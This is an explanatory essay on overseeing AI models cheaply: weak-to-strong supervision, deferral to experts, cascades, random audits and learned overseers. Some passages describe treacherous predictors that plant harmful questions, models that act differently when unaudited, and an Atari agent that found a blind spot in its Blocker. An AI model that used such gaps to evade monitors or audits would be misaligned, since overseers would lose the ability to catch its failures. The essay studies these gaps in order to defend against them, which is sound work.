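Burns and colleagues describe two ways the difference could make their results too optimistic. One is that a future model trained on human writing may be very good at predicting what people will say. If it learns to give the answers people would approve of, it will repeat their mistakes. The large students in the experiments had no similar practice in predicting small models. The larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than the smaller ones did, which is encouraging only if the same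 holds for human supervisors. The experiment that added the weak answer to each question suggests it might not, since students that could easily predict their supervisor recovered almost none of the gap.

Their other worry is that the student's training data may already include examples of people solving such tasks. Weak labels would then only have to draw out knowledge that people have already written down. Knowledge that no person has expressed might be much harder to draw out. The photograph experiment partly answers this worry, because the vision models had not been trained on any class labels before they learned from AlexNet. But people find it easy to recognise objects in photographs, so the experiment doesn't show that a student can express knowledge that no person has.

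Defenders of the research can reply that the known answers serve mainly to measure success, since researchers have to develop a method where they can check it before anyone uses it where they can't. This is reasonable, but a method may end up fitted to the answers used to check it, as Anthropic's results suggest. Burns and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of development.

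They also propose a more direct test, in which eight- or nine-year-old children supervise a strong model on questions that adults can check. Children's mistakes may be closer than a small model's to the mistakes adults would make when supervising a superhuman system. None of the experiments described here tried this.

### Mistakes that an average recovery hides

Recovery is an average, so a high value can hide frequent failures on one kind of input. Suppose the supervisor is right 75% of the time, the ceiling is 95% and the student reaches 91%, a recovery of 80%. Suppose also that the student has learned from its supervisor to get one kind of input wrong every time. If that kind makes up 5% of all inputs, it accounts for more than half of the student's remaining mistakes.

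The film reviews show that this can happen. If positive and negative reviews were equally common, the average error on labelled reviews would fall from 22% to 19.5%, and someone looking only at that average would not notice that the error on positive reviews had risen slightly.

The hardest inputs are a particular concern because supervisors often leave them out or label them badly. Selection by agreement also removes them from the training data. On OlympicArena, for example, it kept only 746 of 6,020 problems, presumably the easier ones. Burns and colleagues trained models on correct answers to easy chess puzzles. These models did better than models without that training on average and on puzzles somewhat harder than those they had trained on. On the most difficult puzzles, they did no better, and sometimes slightly worse.

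We also can't assume that the student will be less confident when it is likely to be wrong. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* derives limits on the student's accuracy and calibration, and finds that both depend on having a well-calibrated supervisor and not training the student for too long. *Trust Functions* warns that confident but wrong labels can badly disrupt training when the inputs change, and tries to learn which labels to trust. The confidence term in Burns and colleagues' method may also make calibration worse, because it encourages the student to be confident in its own answer even when the supervisor is right. Engineers who use it should therefore test calibration separately.

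If the student has learned a mistake from the assessor, sending a doubtful claim back to her will help only if she judges it more accurately the second time. She may need a soil report or much more time to do so.

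## Passing hard inputs back to the expert

An insurer can let the model decide most claims and send the rest to the assessor. Researchers use the term "deferral" for passing an input to the expert instead of using the learned model's answer. Deferral is one way to satisfy premise 4 of the argument from cost, which allows the model to make mistakes if someone catches them in time. Deferral works only if a cheap program can recognize the claims that need the assessor without knowing what she would decide.

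### When to ask

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, showed that a pattern-recognition program that may decline to answer should do so when its expected loss from answering is greater than the loss from declining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a case with two possible answers. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for declining. The program should answer "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 80%, "no" if it is below 20%, and otherwise decline. It should answer "yes" at both 88% and 96%, so it only has to determine correctly which side of each threshold an input is on.

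Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from how often the program declines at each threshold. Suppose raising the threshold from a 10% chance of error to 11% lets the program answer another 2% of inputs. About 10.5% of those extra answers will be wrong, which adds 0.21 percentage points to the error rate. Adding up these increases from a threshold of zero gives the total error rate without any labels, but only if the program's probabilities are right.

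Chow's rule treats the cost of declining as fixed. An expert can also be wrong, so the insurer has to compare two expected losses. If *L* is the loss from a wrong decision and *C* is the assessor's fee, it should ask her when

L × Pr(model is wrong) > C + L × Pr(assessor is wrong)

or, after dividing by *L*, when she would reduce the chance of a mistake by more than *C*/*L*. Suppose she charges $20 and is wrong 2% of the time. On a $500 claim, *C*/*L* is 4%, so it is worth asking her only if the model's chance of error is above 6%. On a $60,000 claim, *C*/*L* is about 0.03%, and it is worth asking her if the model is even slightly less reliable than she is. A model with a 5% chance of error should therefore decide the small claim itself and pass on the large one.

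### The limit on savings

If the model runs on every input at a cost of *c*, and the expert also answers a share *d* of them at a cost of *C* each, the average cost per input is

c + dC

The expert alone would cost *C*, so using the model cuts costs by a factor of *C*/(*c* + *dC*), which is always less than 1/*d*. At a deferral rate of 5%, the insurer can't cut its costs more than twentyfold, however cheap the model is. If an assessor costs $20 per claim and the model costs one cent, the average cost is $1.01 per claim. Making the model free would save one cent per claim, while reducing the deferral rate to 2% would save 60 cents.

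The limit on time savings is lower if the deferred inputs also take the expert longest. In the earlier example, the hard 2% of claims took up 27% of the assessor's time, so passing on only those claims cuts that time by less than a factor of four, instead of a factor of fifty.

When the model is not much cheaper than the expert, its own cost matters too. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) gives an example where a large language model costs 2.7 times as much as a small one. If the small model decides 80% of inputs, the average cost is 1 + 0.2 × 2.7 = 1.54, or 43% less than using the large model for everything. But if it passed more than 63% of inputs to the large model, the pair would cost more than the large model alone.

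### The model's own confidence

The simplest way to choose which inputs to defer to the expert is to set a threshold and defer every input for which the model's confidence falls below it. Engineers call a series of models linked this way, from cheapest to most expensive, a cascade.

Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested cascades for the online learning site Khan Academy. The models had to judge whether a student's conversation with a chatbot about a mathematics problem met a marking criterion. Three experts had made each of 2,100 such judgements, and their majority verdict counted as correct. Each small model gave a verdict, then rated the probability that the verdict was right from 0 to 100. If this rating was below the threshold, the cascade used the verdict of a larger model from the same company.

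The table gives each model's kappa, a measure of agreement with the experts that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The last column shows how often the small model is more confident in a correct verdict than in a wrong one (0.5 is chance).

| Small model | Its kappa | Larger model's kappa | How well confidence separates right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.783 | 0.819 | 0.857 |
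| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.677 | 0.770 | 0.757 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.740 | 0.810 | 0.678 |

The best cascade, which used the Claude models, had a kappa of 0.802. It cost 76% less than the larger model alone and took 61% less time on average. But the small model alone was already almost as good as the large one, with 91.7% of its verdicts correct compared with 92.9%, and the cascade closed about half of that gap.

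The Gemini cascade could not close the gap at any threshold. Its small model got about one verdict in ten wrong, yet it gave only three confidence values, all close to 100%. Its average confidence was 99.4% when the experts were unanimous and 98.0% when they were split.

Claude Haiku's confidence fell from 91% to 83% on the split verdicts, which suggests that its confidence reflects real difficulty. But it also means the cascade tends to pass inputs back to the expert when even experts disagree about them, and asking one more expert may not settle those.

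The savings extend beyond marking. Across five benchmarks and nine ways of scoring confidence, *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) found that two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model available for the same money. Adding a third model improved accuracy on four of the five benchmarks when the researchers simulated a confidence score that separated right from wrong answers with a value of 0.9, which no small model in Burleigh's test reached.

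Someone also has to set the threshold, usually from a small sample of labelled inputs. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) points out that an earlier method frequently missed its quality target because the sample was small. *Conformal Cascade* instead uses the prediction sets described earlier. It accepts the small model's answer if the set contains only that answer, and otherwise passes the input on. An insurer using it would send a claim to the assessor if the set contained both "pay" and "refuse". The user chooses how many mistakes to tolerate, but the guarantee again holds only on average, over inputs like those in the sample.

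### Predicting whether the expert would do better

The insurer can use the model's confidence to estimate only how likely the model is to be wrong, but the decision rule also depends on how likely the assessor is to be wrong. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) studies when it is safe to ignore the expert's chance of error. Confidence is enough if the expert is equally reliable on every input, because the expert then helps most on the inputs where the model is weakest.

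The model's confidence is not enough to decide which claims to send if the expert is a specialist. If the model is unsure about a stolen brooch, sending the claim to an assessor who knows plumbing but not antique jewellery costs $20 and could make the decision worse. Relying on confidence also wastes fees on claims that nobody can decide, such as one neighbour's word against another's. Finally, confidence that was accurate on the training inputs may not be accurate on new ones if the input distribution changes.

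Learning to defer means training a program to decide when to call on the expert, sometimes training the cheap model along with it. Jitkrittum and colleagues kept the cheap model and the expert fixed and trained a small third model on examples with known right answers. In one version, an example counted as 1 if only the expert was right, −1 if only the cheap model was right, and 0 otherwise. The third model learned to predict this number, and the cascade deferred if the prediction was greater than the cost of asking the expert. Methods of this kind did significantly better than deferring based on the cheap model's confidence in all three of the difficult situations. An insurer using such a method would need to know the right verdicts for past claims as well as the assessor's verdicts.

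If the goal is only to match the expert, her labels are enough. In *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020), Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé trained a learner to label words in sentences, for example as names of people or places. They used DAgger, which normally gets a label from the expert for every situation the learner reaches, but added a quick rule of thumb, such as looking the word up in a list of names. A second model, the difference classifier, predicted whether the expert would disagree with the rule. When the learner's prediction for a word was uncertain, it used the rule's label if the classifier predicted agreement and otherwise got a label from the expert.

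The difficulty is that the classifier gets feedback on only one side. If it wrongly predicts that the expert would agree, nobody asks her, so the mistake never appears in its training data. Brantley and colleagues therefore used a method called apple tasting, after the problem of learning which apples taste good when you find out only by biting them. The program sometimes asks the expert even though the classifier predicts agreement. In the basic version, it does so with probability

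√((m + 1) / t)

where *t* is the number of questions it has asked so far and *m* is the number of mistakes they have revealed. After 100 questions and three mistakes, the probability is 20%. After 10,000 questions and three mistakes, it is 2%.

Brantley and colleagues tested the program on names in English news, key phrases in scientific papers and parts of speech in Greek, with a simulated expert. It asked fewer questions than any of the methods they compared it with. Without apple tasting, it learned quickly on the first two tasks but stopped improving at a much lower level. On the Greek task, apple tasting made little difference. On names, even with apple tasting, the program never quite matched the version without a difference classifier, probably because the classifier became too confident too soon. They also warn that predicting disagreement can be as hard as the original task. If there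 are only two possible labels, for example, knowing that the expert disagrees with the rule of thumb gives you her label.

### Asking when several models disagree

Another method is to keep several models that all fit the expert's past answers, and ask her when they disagree. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 candidate rules for deciding claims, one of which always matches the assessor. If the rules agree on a claim, the program uses their answer. If they disagree, it asks the assessor and discards every rule that got the claim wrong. The program never makes a mistake, because it never discards the matching rule. Each question removes at least one rule, so the program asks at most 999 questions, however many claims arrive.

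This is a simple example of "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning. *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning* (Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison) gives the general definition. For each input, the learner must either give an answer or output "I don't know". With high probability, all its answers must be close to the right ones, and the number of "I don't know" outputs must stay below a fixed limit. An opponent may choose the inputs, so this guarantee, unlike the conformal one, still holds when the input distribution changes.

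But avoiding every mistake can require a huge number of questions. Walsh and colleagues mention a combination lock that opens with only one setting. With 20 switches, there are about a million settings, and each candidate rule picks a different one as the setting that opens the lock. The rules therefore disagree about every new setting, so a program that asks whenever they disagree may need about a million questions. If it always predicted that the lock would stay shut, it would make only one mistake, but for some locks even one mistake is unacceptable.

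Some of the candidate models may also be malicious. Christiano had proposed searching for questions on which the predictors disagree and asking a person those questions. Jessica Taylor points out in *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* that a malicious predictor could exploit this by disagreeing on purpose about a strange question that does harm when a person reads it. In her scheme, the system takes questions in the order they arrive and asks the person only when predictors with a good record disagree. A malicious predictor can still wait for a harmful question to arrive, but it can't make one up. Taylor hoped to prove that such a system would not ask too many questions, but the post contains no proof.

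### A guarantee for imitating the expert

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves a guarantee of this kind for an expert who may act partly at random. A single answer from such an expert may not rule out any candidate, so the paper's program weights the candidates instead of discarding them.

1. The program starts with a list of possible models of the expert and a weight for each. Whenever the expert acts, it raises the weights of the models that made her action more likely.
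2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps a leading group. A model belongs to the group if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
3. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any leading model gives to that action.
4. It acts with these probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the expert to act.

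Suppose one leading model gives a 90% chance that the assessor will pay a claim, and another gives an 80% chance. Their probabilities of refusal are then 10% and 20%. The program pays with probability 80%, refuses with probability 10%, and asks the assessor with probability 10%. If a third leading model gives only a 5% chance that she will pay, the program asks her with probability 85%.

If one of the leading models is an exact model of the expert, the program never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than she would, so it never takes an action on its own that she would never take. Adding a malicious model to the leading group can only increase the number of questions to the expert, because an added model can only lower the minimum probabilities or leave them unchanged.

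Cohen and colleagues also limit the number of questions. If θ_t is the probability of asking at step *t*, |*A*| the number of possible actions and *w* the starting weight of the exact model, then on average

Σ θ_t³ ≤ |A| (24/w + 12) / α³

The sum stays finite even over an endless run, so the program must query the expert less and less often. The chance that the exact model ever leaves the leading group is at most α/*w*, so α must be much smaller than *w* for this bound to be useful.

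One test of the method used an invented travel agency, where the expert recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. The program started with about half a million possible models of the expert and ran 20 times, for 32,768 steps each. It asked the expert about 487 questions per run, and no client left. About three steps in eight involve a request from a client, so the expert handled roughly 4% of the requests.

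The formula gives a far weaker limit than this. With the α = 10⁻¹⁴ used in these runs, and if all the models start with equal weight, it limits the sum of cubed probabilities to about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The sum can't exceed 32,768 anyway, because there are only that many steps. The formula proves that questions eventually become rare, but not that this happens within any useful time.

Another theorem shows that if an event, such as a client leaving, is extremely unlikely when the expert makes every decision, it is also unlikely with the program, provided the exact model stays in the leading group. Unlike the bounds for behaviour cloning and DAgger, this one doesn't require a limit on how bad the outcome can be. It also doesn't require the task to restart after a failure. But the bound falls very slowly as the event becomes rarer. In the travel example, it drops below 100% over a full run only for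 events to which the expert gives a probability below about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹), so it isn't useful for a one-in-a-million accident.

The proofs also assume that the list contains an exact model of the expert. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic in many settings, because a computer model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. If every leading model overlooks the same sign of fraud, the models agree and the program doesn't ask. The title of a forum post about the result, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, therefore claims more than the theorems can support for human experts. (Inner alignment is the problem of ensuring that a trained model doesn't pursue goals of its own.)

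A program that always asked for help, or never acted, would be safe but useless. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025), in *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, prove that a program with a mentor can also do its job well. As the run gets longer, its average shortfall from the mentor's performance and its rate of questions both approach zero, even if some mistakes can't be undone. They assume that the mentor's way of deciding comes from a simple enough class and that what the program learns in one situation also applies to similar ones. Whether the second assumption holds depends on how the program measures similarity. For example, two houses may look almost identical in the claim files although one stands on clay and the other on rock, so what the program learns about one may not apply to the other.

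### Drafts that the expert checks

When the expert is a large language model, it can check everything the cheap model writes and still finish sooner than if it had written the text itself. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) showed how to do this without changing the large model's output distribution.

1. The small model drafts the next few tokens, for example five.
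2. The large model processes the whole draft in one run and calculates the probability it would have given to each token.
3. Starting from the left, the program compares the two probabilities. It keeps a token if the large model's probability *p* is at least as high as the small model's *q*. Otherwise it keeps the token with probability *p*/*q*.
4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from a corrected distribution, which contains only tokens that the small model made too unlikely. If it keeps the whole draft, it adds one more token from the large model.

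Suppose the large model suggests leek soup 60% of the time and a tart 40%, while the small one suggests soup 80% of the time and a tart 20%. When the small model suggests a tart, the program always keeps it. When it suggests soup, the program keeps it with probability 60/80, so soup appears in 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of answers. In the remaining 20% of cases, the program replaces the soup with a tart, which brings the tart to 40%. The same calculation works for any draft, and a bad one only causes more rejections.

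As in on-policy distillation, the large model can check a text faster than it can write one because it can process all the tokens at once. A large model also spends much of its running time reading its parameters from memory, and it needs to read them only once to check the whole draft.

If the program keeps each drafted token with probability *a*, independently of the others, and the draft has *k* tokens, one run of the large model produces on average

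(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

tokens. With *a* = 0.8 and five drafted tokens, the average is 3.69. If the small model takes 5% as long per token as the large one, drafting adds 25% to the time, and the whole process is about three times as fast as usual. But the large model does 63% more arithmetic, because it also processes tokens that the program then discards. Speculative decoding therefore keeps the expert's reliability and saves time, but it doesn't reduce the expert's workload.

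Leviathan and colleagues made an 11-billion-parameter model run two to three times faster. More recent measurements vary widely. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports a nearly fivefold speed-up on average for a 70-billion-parameter model. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) confirmed that the output distribution stayed the same on consumer hardware, but measured at most a 1.61-fold speed-up. Three plausible set-ups were slower than normal decoding. In one of them, software overhead made each step of the small model take longer than a step of the large one.

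The method also needs idle processing power. *AgentSpec* (2026) measured a speed-up of more than 2.5 times when a server handled one request at a time, but speculative decoding was slower than ordinary decoding when the server handled more than 32 at once. *Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that, on a widely used server program, the large model's checking took up most of the running time and speeds were well below the theoretical maximum.

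A human assessor can't read five drafted verdicts at the same time, so an insurer can't rely on saving time this way. Drafts would help the assessor only if she could check one much faster than she could decide the claim herself.

### When the expert answers too late

Deferral works only when the decision can wait for the expert. A claim can usually wait until Monday, but a driver who is handed control of a car one second before a crash has too little time to prevent it. In a cascade, deferral also makes the hardest inputs the slowest, because they go through both models. The 61% saving in Burleigh's test is an average, and a student whose answer is passed to the larger model waits longer than if it had gone there directly.

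Hard inputs may also arrive together. Suppose an assessor can handle 20 deferred claims a day and normally receives 10. If a storm sends her 300 in one day, she will need about four weeks to clear the backlog.

Sometimes the system can do something safe while it waits, as when a crane stops with its load in the air. As another partial solution, Taylor suggests predicting which questions will come up and asking the person in advance about those on which the predictors disagree. The search for these questions should be weak and not look inside the predictors, so that a malicious predictor can't steer it towards a harmful question. Asking in advance helps only with questions that someone can foresee. In Christiano's counterfactual loop, the overseer may answer after the machine has acted, which helps train the machine but can't stop a bad trade.

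### Confident mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

The main objection to deferral is that a model may be most confidently wrong on the inputs where it most needs help. A model trained only on burst-pipe claims may mistake a new kind of fraud for another burst pipe and approve it with 99% confidence. The insurer would then pay for expert review of claims that are merely unclear and still lose money on the fraud.

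In the earlier example, the insurer's model makes 698 mistakes in 100,000 claims, 600 of them on hard claims. If the model defers 90% of those 600 claims to an assessor who decides them correctly, 158 mistakes remain. If it is confident in half of the 600 and defers only the other half, 398 remain. The deferral rate may be the same in both cases, because the model can defer other claims instead.

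Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. If two models each get 30% of hard yes-or-no claims wrong independently, they are both wrong on 9%. If they always make the same mistakes, they are both wrong on 30% and never disagree. Models trained on the same labels may make nearly the same mistakes. The jet taggers described earlier had different designs but made very similar predictions after learning from the same teacher.

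The guarantees for disagreement avoid this problem by assuming that one of the candidates is right. This is more plausible when the candidates are more varied, but they then disagree more often, so the insurer has to pay the assessor more. If the candidates are too similar, the insurer pays her very little but doesn't ask her about the claims they all get wrong, so those errors go unnoticed.

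## Random checks and rare failures

Deferral misses the mistakes that a model makes with high confidence. An insurer can catch some of them by having its assessor audit randomly chosen claims, regardless of the model's confidence. These audits also show how often the model fails in use, which is the most direct evidence of whether it is as reliable as the assessor.

### What a random audit guarantees

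Suppose the insurer audits only the claims that arrive on Mondays and retrains the model on the assessor's answers. Those claims include damage from the weekend, so the model may become very good at assessing burst pipes but stay bad at assessing the business claims that arrive midweek. The audit results would be excellent and would never reveal the problem.

Christiano's coin flip prevents this, as he points out in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, because it selects inputs only after the model has acted. A model that can't predict the coin can't behave differently on audited inputs. Each failure has the same chance *q* of an audit, whatever caused it, so on average

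audited failures = q × all failures

This holds even if the inputs change from day to day, or if some part of the model would misbehave whenever it wasn't being checked. It stops holding if the model can predict the coin flips, though Christiano doubts that engineers will ever need a cryptographic random number generator. He thinks this arrangement is more than most applications need. He wants to show that a robust solution with fairly low overhead exists, and therefore that misleading patterns in the training data are unlikely to rule out supervised learning as a way of controlling very powerful systems.

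The guarantee covers only averages. If the model mishandles 1% of claims, auditors will find mistakes in about 1% of the claims they check. But they will almost certainly miss a disastrous mistake that happens once a year, and even if they found it, they would be too late to prevent it.

### How many audits a rare failure takes

At Christiano's example audit rate of 0.001%, about 100,000 failures go unnoticed on average before an audit finds one. If each failure is a wrong payment of $500, the insurer has lost about $50 million by then. Auditing 1% of claims would reduce the expected loss before the first discovery to about $50,000, but the assessor would have to check 1,000 of every 100,000 claims, at a cost of $20,000.

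If the audits find no failures, the insurer can still estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. By the same arithmetic as for the frozen pipes, if the model fails on a share *p* of inputs, about 3/*p* random audits have only a 5% chance of all being clean. So if that many audits are all clean, the insurer can conclude with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than *p*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean audits needed | Cost at $20 each | Decisions needed at an audit rate of 0.001% |
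|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $6,000 | 30 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $60,000 | 300 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $6 million | 30 billion |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | $60 million | 300 billion |

A single failure raises the number of audits needed from about 3/*p* to 4.7/*p*. If the model or the claims change, the old audits provide little evidence.

The assessor also makes mistakes. If she is wrong 2% of the time, 300,000 audits will include about 6,000 wrong verdicts, so even a perfect model would appear to make mistakes. The insurer would have to investigate every disagreement, and would still miss the cases where she and the model make the same mistake. To show that the model is as reliable as she is on one-in-100,000 failures, the insurer would also need to know how often she fails in this way, which would take just as many checks by someone more accurate.

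The insurer can learn more from the same number of audits by auditing some claims at a higher rate than others. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) describes a method that concentrates labels on inputs where the model is uncertain and still gives valid confidence intervals. In the earlier example of 100,000 claims, there are 600 mistakes on the 2,000 hard claims and 98 on the rest. Auditing 1,000 claims at random would find about seven mistakes. If the insurer can recognise the hard claims, it could instead audit a random quarter of them and 0.5% of the others, which would take 990 audits and find about 150 mistakes. To estimate the total, it would count each mistake found on a hard claim as four and each of the others as 200.

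But a new kind of fraud that looks like an ordinary burst pipe would have only a 0.5% chance of being audited, half the previous chance. So the insurer should always keep the audit rate above zero for claims that look easy.

### One expert answer for 100,000 questions

In *active learning for opaque predictors*, Christiano asks how much a better choice of questions could help. He distinguishes persistent bad predictions in situations that people rarely or never check from a few bad predictions with catastrophic results. He considers the persistent errors more fundamental and concentrates on them.

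In his version of the problem, a system answers 100,000 questions a day by predicting what a person would say, and the person has time to answer only one. A day is good if all 100,000 predictions are acceptable and bad otherwise. The aim is to guarantee as few bad days as possible.

He measures predictions by their log loss in bits. The loss is one bit if the system gave the person's actual answer a probability of 1/2, and ten bits if it gave that answer a probability of 1/1,024. He assumes that some good predictor exists, and that over any series of questions the system's total loss is at most 10 bits more than this predictor's. A day is good if the system's expected loss for that day is within one bit of the good predictor's.

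Suppose the person answers a question chosen at random. On a bad day, the system's expected loss over all the questions is at least one bit more than the good predictor's. The person answers one question in 100,000, so on average the answer reveals at least 1/100,000 of a bit of this extra loss. The revealed losses can't add up to more than 10 bits, so the expected number of bad days is at most

10 / (1/100,000) = 1,000,000

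or about 2,700 years of them.

Christiano doubts that any strategy can guarantee fewer than about 1,000 bad days. Suppose there are 1,024 equally plausible models of the person (10 bits), and one of them is right. As with the combination lock described earlier, each model predicts a surprising answer to only one question, and that question is different for each model, so an ordinary answer to it rules out only that model. Until the person answers the question where the right model predicts a surprise, the system gives the surprising answer too low a probability and every day is bad. This search can take 1,023 days.

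If the system kept an explicit list of models, and at least one in 1,000 was about as good as the good predictor, it could get close to this limit by asking the question each day on which the models' predictions differ most. But a predictor may be opaque, like a large neural network, and give a prediction without listing the models behind it. Its uncertainty is then a poor guide to which questions to ask. If it gives leek soup a probability of 60%, it may lack information about the person, or the person may really choose soup 60% of the time, in which case it would learn nothing by asking. To choose questions well, we would have to know how far the system falls short of the good predictor, and its output doesn't show this.

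Christiano considered having the predictor generate questions that it predicts it will answer badly. When that prediction is right, the person's replies correct real mistakes. Otherwise the predictor still learns something about its weaknesses, but this may be exponentially slower. He also wants a solution that works against adversarial errors. For example, the predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that it is in a simulation whose operator misleads it at a few chosen moments.

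In a harder version, each question can lead to further questions, as in iterated amplification. To count the prime numbers with 100 binary digits, someone might ask how many begin with 10, then how many begin with 100 and with 101, and so on. One absurd answer many levels down would make the total wrong, and there are far too many possible questions to check them all.

### Partial answers

The closest thing to an answer is a method that Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, sketched in 2021 in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. It applies to questions with two possible answers and a person who always answers a given question the same way. Each model of the person has a starting weight, which is at least δ for the right model and at most ε for all the malicious models combined. The system drops models that the person's answers have contradicted. It answers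 by itself if the remaining models all agree, or if those in favour of one answer outweigh the others by more than ε, and otherwise it asks the person.

At first, the two sides are almost equal whenever the system asks, so each reply removes about half of the remaining weight. After about log₂(1/ε) questions, the remaining weight is close to ε. From then on, each question removes at least one model with a weight of δ or more, so at most about ε/δ more questions can follow. With ε at one in 1,000 and δ at one in a million, the total is about 1,010. This total doesn't depend on how many questions arrive each day, which is what Christiano hoped for.

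Christiano agreed that the sketch "settles the query complexity question for Bayesian predictors and deterministic humans", where Bayesian predictors are those that keep weights for a list of models. But he thought that ε/δ might be 2^100 or more, and nobody could answer that many questions. Michael Cohen, who had written the post, was more optimistic. A treacherous model has to compute both the right answer and when to betray, so he expected an honest model to be simpler and to start with more weight. Christiano replied that part of a program is not always simpler than the whole. If models are a trillion bits long, he would not be surprised if the honest one needed 100 bits more than a treacherous one. Each extra bit halves a model's starting weight.

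The sketch also does not cover the opaque predictors in the original problem. Christiano expects efficient learning methods to run a single model most of the time, as a neural network does, and keeping every plausible alternative running could multiply the computation by ε/δ. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* notes a similar limit for "knows what it knows" learning: guarantees are hard to prove for anything more complicated than a short list of models or a class of linear models.

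Choosing questions does help with opaque networks in practice. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, by Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, studied ambiguous training data, such as pictures that are all either red squares or blue circles. A classifier trained on these might have learned colour or shape, and a label for a blue square would show which one was intended. Pretrained models that chose their own examples needed up to five times fewer labels. This reduction is useful but small compared with the thousandfold difference between Christiano's two figures, and it is not guaranteed in the worst case.

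### A learned overseer in three video games

The insurer could also train a model to imitate the expert and use it to check every decision, instead of having the expert check a few. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this approach on programs that learned Atari games by trial and error. For the first four and a half hours, a person watched every frame and blocked any action about to cause a catastrophe. The researchers then trained a network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions, and it replaced the person for the rest of the training. They set its threshold to favor blocking safe actions over missing dangerous ones.

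The researchers defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, and as shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders. Without oversight, the programs caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, they caused none in these two games and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker even stopped a program that the researchers had previously rewarded for moving the paddle close to the bottom.

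In Road Runner, the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. The Blocker reduced deaths from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, which is still about 100 deaths in a million frames. Road Runner was a harder test because the program could die at the right moment to repeat part of the first level, where it scored more points than on the second.

An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare for about 16 million frames. The program then learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker failed to block this, probably because the position looked unlike its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 training frames and trained the Blocker again. The final death rate was 0.0001 per frame, down from 0.002.

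Audits of only the first few million frames would have been misleadingly reassuring, because the program had not yet found the weakness. Audits throughout training would have revealed it fairly soon. At 0.002 deaths per frame, someone checking frames at random would have needed about 500 checks on average to find a death. Random audits work well against a failure that keeps happening, but they would be no use if the first death were real.

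The experiment also shows why examples of rare failures are expensive. In Pong, the person spent 0.8 seconds on each frame, one frame in 166 contained an attempted catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 examples:

0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 ≈ 4.4 hours

Once the program had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about every 100,000 frames, so collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. The networks were small by today's standards, so the death rates are a poor guide to current models. But a larger overseer faces the same problem if the system it oversees benefits from the overseer's mistakes.

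### Estimating failures nobody has seen

Researchers have recently tried to estimate how often a language model will fail before they have seen it fail. A model that refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times may comply the next time. For each request, researchers can measure the probability of a failure, rather than only whether a single reply failed.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this chance for requests about making dangerous chemical and biological substances, and found that the success rates of the riskiest requests follow a regular pattern. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests succeeds with probability e^(−12), or about 0.0006%, and the riskiest of 1,000 with probability e^(−6), or 0.25%. The exponent has halved, and the pattern predicts that it will halve again each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The riskiest of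 10,000 requests should then succeed about 5% of the time, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 22% of the time. In a test of 1,000 requests with one reply each, probably none would have succeeded.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader test, which included forecasts from as few as 100 requests, 72% were that close. The forecasts in this broader test were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence. The method fits a line to only the ten riskiest requests in the sample, so a different sample can change the forecast a lot. It also assumes that the test requests come from the same source as requests in actual use.

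Other methods look for rare replies to a given request. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, too small to measure by ordinary sampling. It splits a rare event into stages and multiplies their probabilities. If there are nine stages and one in ten of the runs that reach each stage pass it, the probability of passing all nine is one in a billion. With 1,000 runs per stage, this method can give an estimate from 9,000 runs instead of billions. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) regularly redirect sampling to unfinished replies that look likely to end in failure, judging by the model's internal state. On safety tasks with small and large models, this was more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling.

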